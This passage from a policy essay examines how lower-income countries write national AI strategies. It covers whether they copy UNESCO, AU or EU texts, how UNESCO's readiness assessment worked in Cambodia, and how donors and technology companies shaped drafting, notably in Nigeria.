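Faveri and Bhasin's 74 documents include those of the United States, Germany and Japan as well as Lesotho's, so an average over all of them might not describe either richer countries or emerging economies. *Structural consistency in AI governance*, a study of Chinese policy, summarises earlier comparisons as showing that richer countries tend to stress ethical governance and transparency, while emerging economies more often stress industrial upgrading.

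The appendix lists countries by the status and language of their strategies, so readers can see which countries in Africa, Latin America and South Asia the study could have covered.

| Region | Available, with no other language noted | Available in another language | Not accessible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Benin, Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mauritania, Mauritius, Nigeria, Rwanda, South Africa, Zambia | Côte d'Ivoire | Algeria, Ghana, Namibia, Senegal, Sierra Leone |
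| Latin America | Brazil, Mexico, Peru | Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Dominican Republic, Uruguay | None |
| South Asia | Bangladesh, India, Pakistan, Sri Lanka | Nepal | None |

The English-only rule affects Latin America most, where six of the nine countries with a strategy wrote it in Spanish. In Francophone Africa, the rule excludes Côte d'Ivoire, and Senegal is left out because its document was missing, but Benin is included. The exact number of exclusions is uncertain because the appendix marks 20 countries' strategies as written in other languages, while Faveri and Bhasin write that they excluded 11. The first column contains 18 countries, under a third of the 63 worldwide whose strategies were available with no other language noted.

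The appendix doesn't give results for individual countries, but only six of the 74 documents lack the theme of ethical use. Even if all six came from these 18 countries, at least 12 of the 18 would still have a strategy that includes it. Ethical language is therefore common in the Global South too, at least where governments publish in English. The 23 strategies with human rights as a goal could include all 18 countries or none of them, so the figures don't show whether poorer countries care less about rights than richer ones.

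### Who could have copied whom?

It is hard to credit UNESCO with the general spread of ethical language, because many strategies used it before UNESCO's members voted on the Recommendation in November 2021. Governments published 35 of the 74 strategies between 2017 and 2020, and at least 29 of those had ethical language, since only six of the 74 lacked it. They could have drawn on several other texts, including the OECD's 2019 principles.

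African governments began writing AI strategies later, so UNESCO had more opportunity to influence them. According to the dates in the OECD's 2026 case study *AI governance in Africa*, only Mauritius and Egypt had adopted a strategy before the UNESCO vote. But governments that wrote later also had more models to draw on. The Global Center on AI Governance's *African countries are racing to create AI strategies* notes that Zambia's strategy commits the country to the AU, UNESCO and OECD texts. Since the three overlap, a sentence about transparency in Zambia's strategy could have come from any of them.

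Faveri and Bhasin found that African countries' national strategies matched the African Union's strategy more closely than European or Nordic-Baltic ones matched their own regional strategies. Only two goals in the African national strategies were missing from the African Union's. The researchers suggest that the African Union's strategy served as a template, perhaps because governments with few AI specialists relied on it heavily.

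This explanation cannot hold for much of the sample, because the AU endorsed its strategy only in July 2024. By the OECD's dates, four of the 11 African countries in the first column above (Mauritius, Egypt, Rwanda and Benin) had adopted strategies before 2024. Ethiopia, Mauritania, Zambia and South Africa published theirs during 2024, some possibly before July. The OECD dates only the strategies of Kenya, Lesotho and Nigeria, and Egypt's updated strategy, to 2025, and Faveri and Bhasin cite a 2024 version of Nigeria's.

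(Even the dates are slippery. Ghana's strategy belongs to 2022, 2023 or 2026, depending on whether one goes by the document, the OECD's table or the cabinet's approval.)

Influence may also have run from countries to the region. Yilma and Wodajo (2025), in *Strategy as Governance*, trace the AU's text to a working group that African ministers requested in 2019. Egypt chaired the group, which first met in February 2021, after Egypt had adopted its own strategy. Moyo and Chetty, in *Decoding Egypt's National AI Strategy through a Just AI Lens*, also say that Egypt helped shape the AU's agenda. If Egyptian officials brought their own priorities to the AU's text, a match between the two documents would not show that Egypt had followed the AU.

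Faveri and Bhasin's measure of similarity may also have favoured Africa. A broad regional document will contain most of what any member state has written, whether or not anyone copied it. The Nordic-Baltic text reads more like a short declaration of values, so it is bound to omit many national goals. A better test would compare how closely the sentences match, and would use drafts and interviews to find out which texts officials consulted.

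Software can compare more documents than two readers can, but this question is hard to answer that way too. According to George Mason University's summary, *Diffusion of power and multiplexed governance* (2026), by J. P. Singh, Manpriya Dua and Amarda Shehu, used topic models, which find groups of words that tend to appear together and represent each document as a mixture of those groups. Countries clustered with one another, but the texts of multilateral organisations mostly fell outside those clusters. The exceptions were the EU and the World Bank, whose approach had much in common with that of many developing countries.

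In *AI's shadow global governance*, Singh reports a Latin American cluster that also includes Spain, and argues that weaker countries are learning from each other. The cluster would fit that explanation better than instruction from UNESCO. However, it comes from a topic model, which mostly reflects how much text each subject gets. If a strategy repeated all ten of UNESCO's principles in three of its eighty pages and spent the rest on skills and data centres, the model would probably place it far from UNESCO's Recommendation.

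### How much weight does ethics get?

Faveri and Bhasin's study counts privacy as "present" whether a document gives it a sentence or a chapter. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) tried to measure emphasis instead. They rated how prominent development and safety were in each of 13 African countries' strategies or policy frameworks, using "safety" broadly to cover ethics, governance and risk management.

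Development got a high rating in all 13. The ratings for safety varied much more:

- high in Morocco and Nigeria
- medium-high in Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda
- medium in South Africa
- low in Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal and Zambia

So nearly half of these governments gave little space to the subject on which 68 of 74 strategies supposedly agree. The results are compatible because a low rating does not mean that a principle is absent. A government could accurately report to UNESCO that its strategy includes ethics even if the document has one paragraph on ethics and forty pages on growth.

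Iluobe and Selvan also read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from ten African governments and the AU. Safety was less prominent in public statements by officials in Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria and Rwanda than in their countries' strategies. The gap was largest in Ethiopia, where the strategy rated medium-high and the public statements low. Strategies may include a section on ethics because they are expected to, while speeches are closer to what politicians want voters and investors to hear. In South Africa, by contrast, safety was slightly more prominent in officials' statements than in the policy framework.

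These ratings are two readers' judgements on a coarse scale, and some are puzzling. Iluobe and Selvan rated Ethiopia's strategy medium-high on safety, but their discussion groups it with those that focus heavily on adoption. They also gave Morocco their top mark, although Faveri and Bhasin list its strategy as still in progress, and *AI governance in North Africa* (Ogoh, Eke and Stahl, 2026) found that the country had no formal one. The three studies evidently differ on which documents count as a national strategy.

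The strategies also leave out similar topics. Iluobe and Selvan found that those that discuss risks mostly mention disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs. Few governments wrote about the concentration of power in a handful of companies or their own dependence on foreign technology, though these might be expected to worry a country that imports nearly all its AI. Kenya's strategy is an exception, with passages on data colonialism (the extraction of a country's data for foreign profit) and the power of platforms.

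Ugwumba (2026) thinks the agreement on development does more harm than any shared ethical vocabulary. He argues that "development" cannot serve as a regulatory standard, and that building governance around it lets companies help write the rules meant to restrain them.

### Are African frameworks copies?

Some African scholars and campaigners object to the similarity itself. In *Decolonizing the governance of artificial intelligence in Africa*, Effoduh (2026) examined the AU's strategy and national initiatives in Morocco and Nigeria. He concluded that they import foreign models with little adaptation to African legal traditions and ways of knowing, and so reproduce colonial hierarchies. He calls this "normative mimicry". He proposes basing governance on African philosophies such as Ubuntu and on "epistemic sovereignty", roughly a society's authority to decide for itself what counts as knowledge.

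Other critics worry more about whether imported rules will work. *Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa* (Plantinga, Shilongo and colleagues, 2024) found that many governments were acting without considering whether the proposed policies were feasible or suited local conditions. Paul Kimumwe of CIPESA, a digital rights organisation based in Uganda, similarly criticises governments that copy models from the global North with little consultation. He points to the reservations that many African states expressed about the Maputo Protocol on women's rights. But the protocol is an African treaty, so his example shows that governments resist demanding texts wherever they come from.

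The evidence of borrowing is stronger in legislation. Yilma and Wodajo note that the AU's strategy names the EU's AI Act, a Canadian act and a British regulation as practices to consider, although Canada had not passed its act and Britain had not formally introduced a regulation. Ethiopia's draft AI law follows the EU's approach of sorting systems by risk and prohibiting some.

Yilma and Wodajo write that African governments drew directly on European instruments for their data protection laws. The AU adopted its own data protection convention in 2014, but by Kimumwe's count only 16 countries have ratified it, while 40 have passed data protection laws. Governments may likewise follow European models rather than the AU's AI strategy, which, unlike the convention, is not binding.

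According to Techpoint Africa's *Africa's AI policy*, the drafters of Nigeria's 2019 data protection regulation took definitions and concepts from the EU's data protection law, sometimes almost word for word. But they left out the duty to report data breaches, strong penalties, and safeguards for people affected by automated decisions. The regulation still led Nigerian companies to pay more attention to how they handled personal data. Its main weakness for AI was these omissions, and a more faithful copy would have protected people better.

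The origins of AI strategies are harder to trace than those of laws, because a legal definition often has a recognisable source, while the idea that AI should be fair could have come from many places. Effoduh may be right about Morocco and Nigeria, but a shared principle is weak evidence of copying unless distinctive wording is shared too.

### Shared principles and local aims

In *AI policies in Africa* (2025), Thompson Gyedu Kwarkye, a researcher at University College Dublin, partly answers the critics by comparing how Ghana and Rwanda made their AI policies. Both governments adopted familiar principles on privacy, bias and human rights, and Rwanda's reflect UNESCO's Recommendation. But they wanted AI for different things. Rwanda's government concentrated on problems such as rural health care and food security, and was wary of foreign technology companies. Ghana's government welcomed foreign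 partners, hoping to attract investors and make the country a regional hub.

Kenya's strategy also combines outside influence with local priorities. *AI for eGovernance* (2026) describes it as mirroring the AU's strategy while also planning AI models for Kenyan languages. These models would meet an obvious local need, since many Kenyans are more at home in a language that commercial models handle badly.

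These examples show only that governments choose their own aims. A country can set its own priorities for farming and health care and still copy in an ethics chapter that nobody intends to use. Localisation in Acharya's sense would mean reworking the ethical principles themselves. Rwanda comes closest, because its policy ties control over data to national security, which Kwarkye traces to the country's history of identity-based violence. This does adapt the principles, but it also moves the emphasis from protecting a person's data against the state to protecting the nation's data against outsiders, so a Rwandan critic of the government might prefer the imported version.

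The AU presents its own approach as independent. For *Strategic paradox*, Turobov (2025) read 99 of its policy documents and public statements from 2017 to 2024 and found that the AU consistently rejected imported ethics and the copying of foreign regulation. Most of the texts were communiqués or broader digital policies with no binding force, so they are better evidence of how African leaders wanted to be seen than of how rules were drafted. Local ethical concepts can also be used superficially. Yilma and Wodajo summarise an argument by the Kenyan writer Nanjala Nyabola that writers on AI often apply Ubuntu without engaging with what it implies about people, communities and nature.

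Kristophina Shilongo, a Namibian policy researcher and one of Plantinga's co-authors, told Techpoint Africa that "copying" is not quite the right word. She said staff from foreign development agencies take part in the drafting and draw on what their own countries have done. She is more concerned that the people AI will affect do not take part. African governments may hold a consultation for only one month, she said, while EU consultations can last up to six months and accept comments from people outside the EU.

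## How does UNESCO assess countries, and what has it found?

Foreign organisations can influence a national AI policy before drafting begins by helping the government identify what it lacks. UNESCO does this through its Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM). A national team answers a long questionnaire about the country's laws, institutions and skills, discusses the answers with outside groups, and publishes a report with recommendations. UNESCO launched the RAM in December 2022, about a year after the vote on the Recommendation.

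### From first contact to roadmap

An annex to UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) sets out the steps of an assessment for the agency's field offices, which can adapt them to the country and the money available. A government may ask for an assessment, or UNESCO's headquarters and field offices may choose a country themselves. Either way, UNESCO needs the government's cooperation because ministries hold much of the information, so it begins by seeking high-level political support.

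At the same time, it sets up a national team. Ideally this includes a UNESCO specialist, a member of the country's National Commission for UNESCO, an official from the ministry responsible for AI, and officials from other ministries such as education. It should also include academics from several disciplines, civil society groups and companies.

UNESCO wants an independent consultant or research organisation to carry out the assessment with this team's support. One such organisation, the Global Center on AI Governance, led the assessments in nine African countries in 2024. UNESCO can also send an adviser from AI Ethics Experts without Borders, a network that gives member states policy advice on request, according to *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024*, a survey by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

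The team starts with a public launch, where politicians declare their support and UNESCO trains the team members. It then fills in the questionnaire, and may stop halfway for a workshop on missing data. Near the end, it presents a draft report to a wider group. UNESCO uses the same workshop to introduce its ethical impact assessment for individual AI systems.

The final report includes a roadmap, which UNESCO draws up in consultation with the government. The roadmap should name the institutions the country needs to build or strengthen. UNESCO publishes the report online, and a government can later ask for a new assessment to measure its progress.

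### What the questionnaire asks

The questionnaire opens with five general questions. The first is whether the government plans to implement the Recommendation "through establishing a national AI Ethics Commission or through other measures". The rest of the questionnaire is divided into five groups, which UNESCO calls dimensions. Each group contains policy questions, which the team answers in words, and requests for figures, which the team can often take from public databases.

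| Dimension | A question about policy | A figure |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory | Does the AI strategy allocate a budget to the measures it recommends? | Score on a cybersecurity index |
| Social and cultural | Is there online content to train AI systems in indigenous languages? | Gender gap in internet use |
| Scientific and educational | Do any courses cover both the technical and the ethical side of AI? | AI publications per person |
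| Economic | Does the country have a strategy for AI's effect on jobs? | Share of job adverts that require AI skills |
| Technical and infrastructural | Does the country help set international AI standards? | Distance to the nearest data centre |

The ten follow-up questions about a country's strategy are the best part of UNESCO's method. They cover, among other things, who wrote the strategy, whether it has a detailed implementation plan, which body is in charge, and whether it requires impact assessments before officials use AI in certain fields. Faveri and Bhasin's comparison recorded only whether a strategy mentioned a theme such as ethics. Marovia's strategy would do well on ethics and impact assessment, but the UNESCO team would also have to report that it had no budget.

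The questionnaire also includes more than twenty questions about whether anyone has evaluated how well a law or policy works. A "no" is useful information, but the team does not have to carry out the missing evaluation, so it can complete the questionnaire without finding out whether any of the laws has an effect.

Some of the figures suit richer countries better. For example, UNESCO asks teams to report the number of Kaggle grandmasters per person (grandmaster is the highest rank on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions). In a country with no grandmasters, this adds little to what the figures on AI graduates already show. The assessment also contains at least one clear mistake. A question about companies' spending on AI services refers to industry code 62, which a footnote defines as stockbroking and commodity trading, but the next group of questions uses the same code for computer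 programming.

### Cambodia's assessment

Cambodia lies outside the three regions, but UNESCO's *Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report Cambodia* (2025) describes unusually clearly how an assessment team worked. The Ministry of Post and Telecommunications initiated the assessment. The Cambodia Academy of Digital Technology, a research and teaching institute, led it with a UNESCO expert from November 2024.

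The academy's staff first answered what they could from published documents. They then divided the questions among 21 state bodies. The telecommunications ministry received 137, the education ministry 59 and the agriculture ministry four. Each body appointed a contact person, who got a spreadsheet, a slideshow on the Recommendation and sample answers from Chile's assessment.

The team produced a preliminary version in less than two months. On 4 February 2025, more than 120 people from government, universities, companies and civil society met to review the draft, and participants then had two weeks to comment. That is half as long as the one-month consultation Shilongo criticised in Africa, but the draft was a diagnosis, and a consultation on the strategy itself was still to come.

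The questions on procurement, or how the state buys goods and services, show how an answer becomes a recommendation. In the questionnaire, UNESCO asks whether a country has laws or policies on buying AI systems. If it does, the team should say whether officials need special approval before a purchase, whether the country keeps a list of certified suppliers, and whether certification covers ethics as well as technical quality.

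Cambodia had only a general procurement law that did not mention AI, and it had no special approval process or list. UNESCO therefore recommended that the government revise the law "to adapt to acquiring AI systems safely". It included this among the high-priority legal reforms to be finished in 2025 or 2026.

This is sensible, because a government has more power over a supplier before it signs a contract than afterwards. But the team only asked whether a rule existed, found none and proposed one, without describing what it should require. In Marovia, a useful rule would let the ministry of social affairs see how the supplier's software scores a household. Parliament could also follow Cambodia's recommendation by requiring suppliers to hold a certificate, but that would not help the widow find out why her payments had stopped.

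UNESCO bases recommendations on numerical indicators in much the same way. Cambodia scored 42 out of 100 in the Open Data Inventory, an international comparison of official statistics, and ranked 152nd of 198 countries. UNESCO advised the country to publish more government data, in formats that computers can read and under licences that allow reuse.

The most pointed finding concerned privacy. The questionnaire includes a question about whether a data protection law holds public and private bodies to different standards. Cambodia's telecommunications ministry was drafting a data protection law that applied only to private bodies. UNESCO noted that the Recommendation calls for privacy protection in both sectors, and it asked the government to examine the draft with the aim of protecting people from the state's own use of their data. The ministry had initiated the assessment, and it designed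 and printed the report, but it still let through this serious criticism of its own bill. This suggests that an assessment can include findings a government doesn't welcome.

### A long list for a small administration

UNESCO gave Cambodia 16 recommendations, most of them with several parts. They include a permanent advisory body, AI ethics officers in public institutions, changes to the criminal code, a shared computing centre, an annual "Khmer AI" conference and a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. At the time, the Cambodian government had only a few pilot projects using AI in public services. People the team consulted named a shortage of skilled staff across ministries as one of the main obstacles to AI policy.

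UNESCO warns in the same report that many countries' AI plans never lead to action, and that governments with little money have to set priorities. Yet it marks ten of the 16 recommendations as high priority. In the summary table at the end, only seven are high priority, and public awareness campaigns have gone from high to low. Each recommendation has a timetable and a list of possible partners, but no cost and no ministry responsible for carrying it out.

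Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock would expect a government in this position to start with the steps outsiders can see. It can set up the advisory body and hold the conference quite quickly, but training officials to question a supplier takes years.

Parts of the report also appear to come from a template. The telecommunications minister and a UNESCO official signed almost identical forewords, so the minister thanks his own government for inviting UNESCO and calls it a pleasure to have worked with the government of Cambodia. A paragraph in the advice on AI literacy praises Saudi Arabia's progress in AI research and suggests how the kingdom could become a global hub. These editing mistakes do not make the findings on Cambodian law wrong. But similar recommendations in many countries might partly reflect a shared template, as well as shared problems.

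Cambodia's telecommunications ministry has drafted an AI strategy for 2025–2030, which is listed in the OECD's *AI initiatives from Cambodia*. According to the OECD's fuller entry, the strategy provides for annual action plans, performance indicators and an evaluation by the end of 2030. UNESCO's assessment had recommended indicators and regular evaluation, so it may have influenced the strategy. But the ministry was already on its second draft when UNESCO's report came out, and experts connected with the UN's economic commission for Asia and the Pacific had commented on that draft. The United Nations University also reports making substantive contributions to the strategy. Because three UN bodies were involved, it is hard to attribute a particular clause to any one of them.

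### How many countries have taken part?

In 2023 UNESCO was working with "several countries" on the readiness assessment. In its review of 2024, UNESCO reported that it had helped 60 member states that year bring the Recommendation's principles into their laws and policies. In November 2025, UNESCO (2025) told the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development that over 70 countries were carrying out the assessment. The last two figures measure different things, because a government can get help with a law without undergoing an assessment, but participation clearly grew fast.

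UNESCO's submission lists projects funded by a foundation, Japan and the European Commission. These cover at most 57 countries, so the published breakdown does not account for the full total.

The total also includes countries at very different stages. Tech Labari's *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (2025) found that Namibia, Botswana and Zimbabwe were still conducting readiness assessments, forming task forces or outlining strategies, and that none had published a full national framework. Discussions there were "largely conceptual" and often depended on donors or universities.

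Other countries have published a report, which can take a while. Laos began its assessment in January 2025. By May 2026 it had launched the report at a national workshop, according to AI Spectrum India's *Lao PDR sets course for national AI strategy*. The Lao technology minister called the assessment a "strategic compass", and the national AI strategy was still to come.

A readiness report describes existing policy and gives advice, so it does not by itself move a country up the five levels of adoption. A country moves up only when its government acts on the roadmap, and UNESCO's total does not show how many have done so. Catalogues can obscure this difference by listing assessments as initiatives. Cambodia's national contact point added the country's assessment to the OECD's database in May 2026, and the database now lists OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026)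 as a separate AI initiative alongside the draft strategy.

The readiness assessment is voluntary and separate from the official reports that UNESCO's Constitution requires. A government can complete the assessment questionnaire and still have to file a report, or it can file a report without undergoing the assessment, which brings an outside consultant into its ministries. The number of assessments doesn't show how many governments have reported.

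### Problems that recur across countries

UNESCO's submission to the science commission also summarises what the assessments have found, with one country as an example of each problem.

| Dimension | Recurring problem | UNESCO's example |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Unclear rules on sharing and managing data | Chile's ministries had trouble coordinating on data |
| Social and cultural | Data and research that leave out women, rural people and speakers of local languages | Women were under 30 percent of Senegal's students in science and technology |
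| Scientific and educational | Shortage of technical skills | 15 percent of South Africans had basic computer skills, against roughly 44 percent worldwide |
| Economic | Little money for research | Indonesia spent 0.2 percent of its national income on research and development |
| Technical | Poor connections outside cities | 17 percent of rural Kenyans had internet access, against 44 percent in towns |

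The commission had asked about obstacles to using AI in science and innovation, so UNESCO presumably chose findings that fitted the question. It describes the problems as consistent or as appearing in "many" assessments but gives no numbers, so readers can't tell, for example, how many countries had unclear data rules.

Most of these problems were known long before AI became a concern. The questionnaire takes figures on internet access and research spending from existing databases, so an assessment mainly collects them in one place. This can still help a minister who has never seen them together. The finding on Chile is different, because no database records whether ministries cooperate and a team has to ask them. Cambodia's team likewise learned that ministries had overlapping responsibilities, and that political tensions between them sometimes delayed the information the team needed.

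UNESCO gives another example from Senegal, where farming or environmental AI tools trained on data from French-speaking cities worked poorly in the countryside and in local languages. This is its only example of how AI systems performed, and it does not name the tools or describe how they were tested.

### Capacity and practice

The assessment was designed to measure what a country is able to do, so it gives only a limited view of what its government is doing. The questionnaire does not call for a list of the AI systems that public bodies use. It does cover whether the government tells people when such systems profile them or make decisions about them, and in Cambodia the team found that officials had no duty to do so. But a state could answer every question in full without revealing that it scores welfare applicants by computer.

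UNESCO also does not ask about social scoring or mass surveillance, the two uses that paragraph 26 of the Recommendation rejects. The 16 recommendations for Cambodia mention surveillance once, in a list of risks that a public awareness campaign should explain. A government that closely monitors its citizens could therefore receive a mostly favorable report covering the country's skills, cables and draft laws.

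One defence is that a country with few AI systems has little practice to examine, and that rules are easier to write before the systems arrive. This is reasonable for Cambodia, but weaker for countries where the police or welfare offices already use AI and a team could ask for the contracts. The ethical impact assessment is supposed to cover individual systems, but somebody has to know a system exists before it can be assessed.

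### When the government helps assess itself

Cambodia's telecommunications ministry leads the country's AI governance. During the assessment, it was drafting the AI strategy, the ethics guideline, the data protection law and the open data policy. It also received about 30 percent of the questions that the academy assigned to state bodies, and its officials had an obvious reason to describe their own drafts favorably.

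UNESCO argues that involving officials was a strength because they learned about the subject by answering the questions, with expert support, and were more committed to the result. An outside team would probably also have struggled to get answers from 21 institutions in a few months. Leaving officials out would be a mistake if the main purpose is to persuade their government to act.

The questionnaire asks teams to name each law or policy and link to it, so that readers can check the text. This makes the assessment easier to check than governments' reports on UNESCO's culture recommendations, which often cite no sources. But a link doesn't show whether anyone applies the law. For that, readers rely on the civil society groups, journalists and academics in the consultation, who may have had little time with the draft and may depend on the ministry for funds or permits.

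The questionnaire also influences its respondents. Those who report that a law is missing usually have to say whether the government is adopting one, and the team will probably list a missing policy as a gap. UNESCO says that one of its goals is to give governments incentives to strengthen their AI policy. An official who answers several pages of questions on strategies, commissions and certification could conclude that every modern country has them, much as officials in the 1960s learned from UNESCO that they needed a science council.

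### Do readiness measures suit African countries?

Other organisations also measure readiness for AI, and several publish indexes that give each country a score and a rank. Diallo, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Case studies of AI policy development in Africa* that these indexes serve the continent badly. They reviewed seven assessment frameworks, not including UNESCO's, and their main test case was the 2022 Government AI Readiness Index by Oxford Insights, a British consultancy.

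That index had the best coverage they found, with at least some data on 52 of the African Union's 55 members, but some of its components had large gaps. One, on open government data, came from a source that covered only 23 African states, and the index gave the others zero. A country that nobody had examined therefore scored the same as one with no open data. Another component, on the quality of engineering education, relied on a world university ranking whose African entries were all from South Africa and Egypt.

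Diallo and colleagues also compared scores with policies in four countries. Mauritius ranked highest in Africa, but they judged its data protection law unclear on enforcement. Kenya scored low on government despite having an AI task force, a ten-year digital plan and a presidential order to draft AI legislation. They thought Angola's rank of 163rd out of 181 countries was about right.

Diallo and colleagues present strong evidence on missing data. Their Kenyan example is less convincing, because a task force, a plan and an order to write a law are all statements of intent. An index that counted them would raise Kenya's score before anything had changed for Kenyans. They also want assessors to read countries' laws and strategies more closely, which would correct some unfair scores but favour governments that produce a lot of documents.

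UNESCO's method already does much of what they ask. Its teams read national laws, talk to officials and explain the context in words. UNESCO also lets them use local data where an international source omits their country. It gives no overall score, so a missing figure cannot lower a country's result.

The method still has some of the same gaps. For several questions on data policy, UNESCO refers teams to the Global Data Barometer, which covered only 23 African states. Cambodia's team found that many of the sources suggested in the questionnaire had no relevant data on the country. UNESCO does not rank countries itself, but its reports repeat rankings by others. The Cambodian report, for example, includes the country's cybersecurity rank, 132nd of 194.

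UNESCO responds to such comparisons by saying that the aim "is not to rank countries against each other" and that the assessment should help governments learn from one another. There is good reason to avoid a ranking, because a country's position depends a good deal on who produces the ranking. *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026), a technical note from the Inter-American Development Bank, found that the major rankings of AI readiness and governance had average correlations of only 33 to 47 percent, where 100 percent would mean they moved together perfectly.

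Because UNESCO does not score countries, ministers can ignore its long reports more easily than they could a large fall in a ranking that newspapers had covered. The lack of a score also makes it harder to tell whether countries are improving, unless a team returns with the same questions. UNESCO invites governments to repeat the assessment, but a government that has not acted on its roadmap has little reason to volunteer.

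### Has anyone evaluated the assessments?

In November 2025, three years after the launch, UNESCO was still working on a synthesis of the completed assessments. The same project was to support follow-up in countries, refine the method and extend it to six more countries. UNESCO says it ensures accountability by publishing the reports and arranging a peer review at its 2025 global forum on AI ethics. It also says it evaluates the process as it goes along, but it organises all of these checks itself.

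In its submission, UNESCO mostly describes what the projects have delivered, such as assessments, consultations and new policy tools. Davis found that it judged its earlier science-policy missions in Africa in much the same way. A more demanding evaluator could return to Cambodia after the 2026 deadline for legal reform and check whether the procurement law had changed and whether any ministry had used it to question or refuse an AI purchase.

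## Who pays for and writes AI policy in lower-income countries?

A readiness assessment requires consultants, workshops and UNESCO staff time, and foreign donors pay for much of this. UNESCO named three of these donors in its 2025 submission to the UN science commission: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American philanthropy that funds work on AI and data; the government of Japan; and the European Commission's department for international partnerships.

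| Funder | Countries covered | What else the money was for |
|---|---|---|
| McGovern Foundation, three projects | 4, then 5, then 6 | Research to guide policy, a synthesis of finished assessments, follow-up in countries, a toolkit on AI and nature, a study of AI and gender |
| Japan, two projects | 18, then 6 | Regional forums where governments share experience |
| European Commission, one project | 18 | Trials of the ethical impact assessment, and the Experts without Borders network |

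UNESCO uses the same basic questionnaire whoever pays, so donors have little room to shape the findings. They have more say over where the work happens. The projects Japan funded, for instance, focused on Africa and small island states.

The science commission had invited details such as budgets and evaluations. UNESCO replied with numbers of countries and lists of products but no budget figures for these projects, so outsiders can't work out what an assessment costs or whether the same money would have paid for two engineers in a ministry. Nearly everything on UNESCO's list is a document, a meeting or a network, which project staff can finish and report to their donor, and nothing on it is a permanent post in a national government.

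### Who helps with the drafting?

Governments also get outside help preparing their AI strategies. Germany's development agency, GIZ, and The Future Society, a non-profit policy institute, supported the Rwandan officials who prepared the AI policy that Rwanda adopted in 2023. Kwarkye found that the Rwandan government had its own priorities, so this support did not make it a German policy.

In Mexico, the British embassy commissioned a report, *Towards an AI Strategy in Mexico* (2018), from two consultancies, Oxford Insights and the Mexican firm C Minds. The Mexican government drew on their work for the strategy it announced that year. Oxford Insights also publishes the Government AI Readiness Index, in which governments score higher if they have a strategy. Because it both advises on strategies and publishes the index, the firm has a commercial interest in governments wanting strategies,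 even if its advice is good. A new president took office in December 2018, and his administration did not continue the Mexican strategy.

Other UN bodies take part, as they did in Cambodia. All these helpers may bring their own assumptions, as Shilongo said of agency staff. But technology companies have a more direct stake, because a national strategy may lead to rules on their products.

### Do companies write their own rules?

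Nigeria's government worked closely with such companies on the strategy it published in April 2025. The case is central to Ugwumba's argument in *Why ‘Development’ Is the Wrong Regulatory Concept for African AI Governance* that the problem starts with the purpose African governments give to AI policy.

He argues that a regulatory concept should help officials classify what they are dealing with, decide what kind of institutions to build, and judge results by a clear standard. In his view, "development" does none of these. In its strategy, the African Union asks foreign partners to help speed up the use of AI in Africa, but also warns that AI from outside the continent may undermine national sovereignty. Both positions count as development, so an official can't use the concept to choose between them when a foreign company offers a contract.

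Ugwumba finds the same problem in the AU's approach to data. The strategy acknowledges that a few companies hold most of the data on Africans, but also promotes policies to make data easier to share. He compares this with the Development Agenda of the World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency for patents and copyright. After nearly twenty years, independent reviewers could not determine the agenda's effect, and governments still disagreed about what "development" meant.

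The next step in his argument concerns companies. If AI is a tool of development, a company that supplies it looks like a partner in development, and nobody asks whether it should help write policy on its own industry. Ugwumba gives these details of the Nigerian case:

- The strategy's drafters wrote that a Google report, *AI Sprinters*, had "guided" them. The report recommends that governments put cloud services first in all their computing, and Google sells cloud services.
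- Meta, Google and Microsoft helped create the workshop at which participants developed the strategy.
- Google separately committed $2.1 million to a fund supporting the strategy's implementation.
- The strategy's map of the AI industry lists Google, Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia as "Platform Enablers" and "Support Systems". It has no category for companies that the state should regulate.

He argues that in other fields, people would recognise this as a conflict of interest. He calls the result regulatory capture, which normally means that an industry has gained control of the body meant to regulate it. He does not think capture requires lobbying here, because the government has already chosen a concept that hides the conflict.

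The Nigerian case is good evidence that companies had access to the drafting, but weaker evidence that they changed the outcome. To show that they did, a researcher would need to compare drafts from before and after the workshop, or find a proposed duty on companies that the drafters dropped. The link to cloud services is the closest to evidence of such influence, but a government might prefer renting computers to building its own data centres simply because renting costs less.

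Ugwumba says that Nigeria is not an exception, but his other examples are about how workers are treated. Kenya's strategy presents the country as a technology hub, while Kenyan data labellers earn $1.32 to $2 an hour and have petitioned parliament over their working conditions. Meta moved its content moderation to Ghana after facing lawsuits in Nairobi. These cases suggest that governments protect such workers poorly, but they don't show that companies helped write the Kenyan or Ghanaian strategy.

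The word "development" also probably doesn't explain why companies have a role in AI policy. By Ugwumba's own account, Rwanda and Kenya organised their policies around development too, yet Rwanda's government was wary of foreign technology firms and Kenya's strategy discusses the power of platforms. Governments in Europe and North America regularly consult technology companies about AI rules without calling it development. The word may still make the companies' role easier to defend. A minister can announce $2.1 million from Google as help for Nigerian start-ups, but might find it harder to announce it as a gift from a company the government is about to regulate.

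Iluobe and Selvan gave Nigeria's strategy a high safety rating, which is weak evidence against the idea that the companies kept safeguards out. However, a strategy can discuss bias and privacy at length without placing a duty on any company, and the rating would not distinguish such a strategy from one that does impose duties.

The strategy is not a law, and this evidence does not show that Google and Meta have co-written one in Nigeria. It will matter more who attends the meetings when officials turn the strategy into a bill. By then, though, the strategy may have settled which problems the bill should address.

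Ugwumba would keep development as a diplomatic aim but replace it with specific standards when officials write rules. For example, a state could require companies to pay outsourced AI workers at least the minimum wage for equivalent domestic jobs, or to store certain data inside the country. An outsider could check compliance with either rule, which is an advantage over most of the Recommendation. But easily checked rules can still be bad policy. Requiring local data storage, for instance, might raise costs for small Nigerian firms more than for Google, which can afford to build a data centre.

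### Why governments ask for outside help

In a country with as few skilled staff as Cambodia, a ministry that refused all outside help might have nobody to write its AI strategy. Companies that build AI systems also know things that few civil servants do, such as what records a system keeps and how much it would cost to explain its decisions. A government that never spoke to these companies could easily write a rule that nobody can follow.

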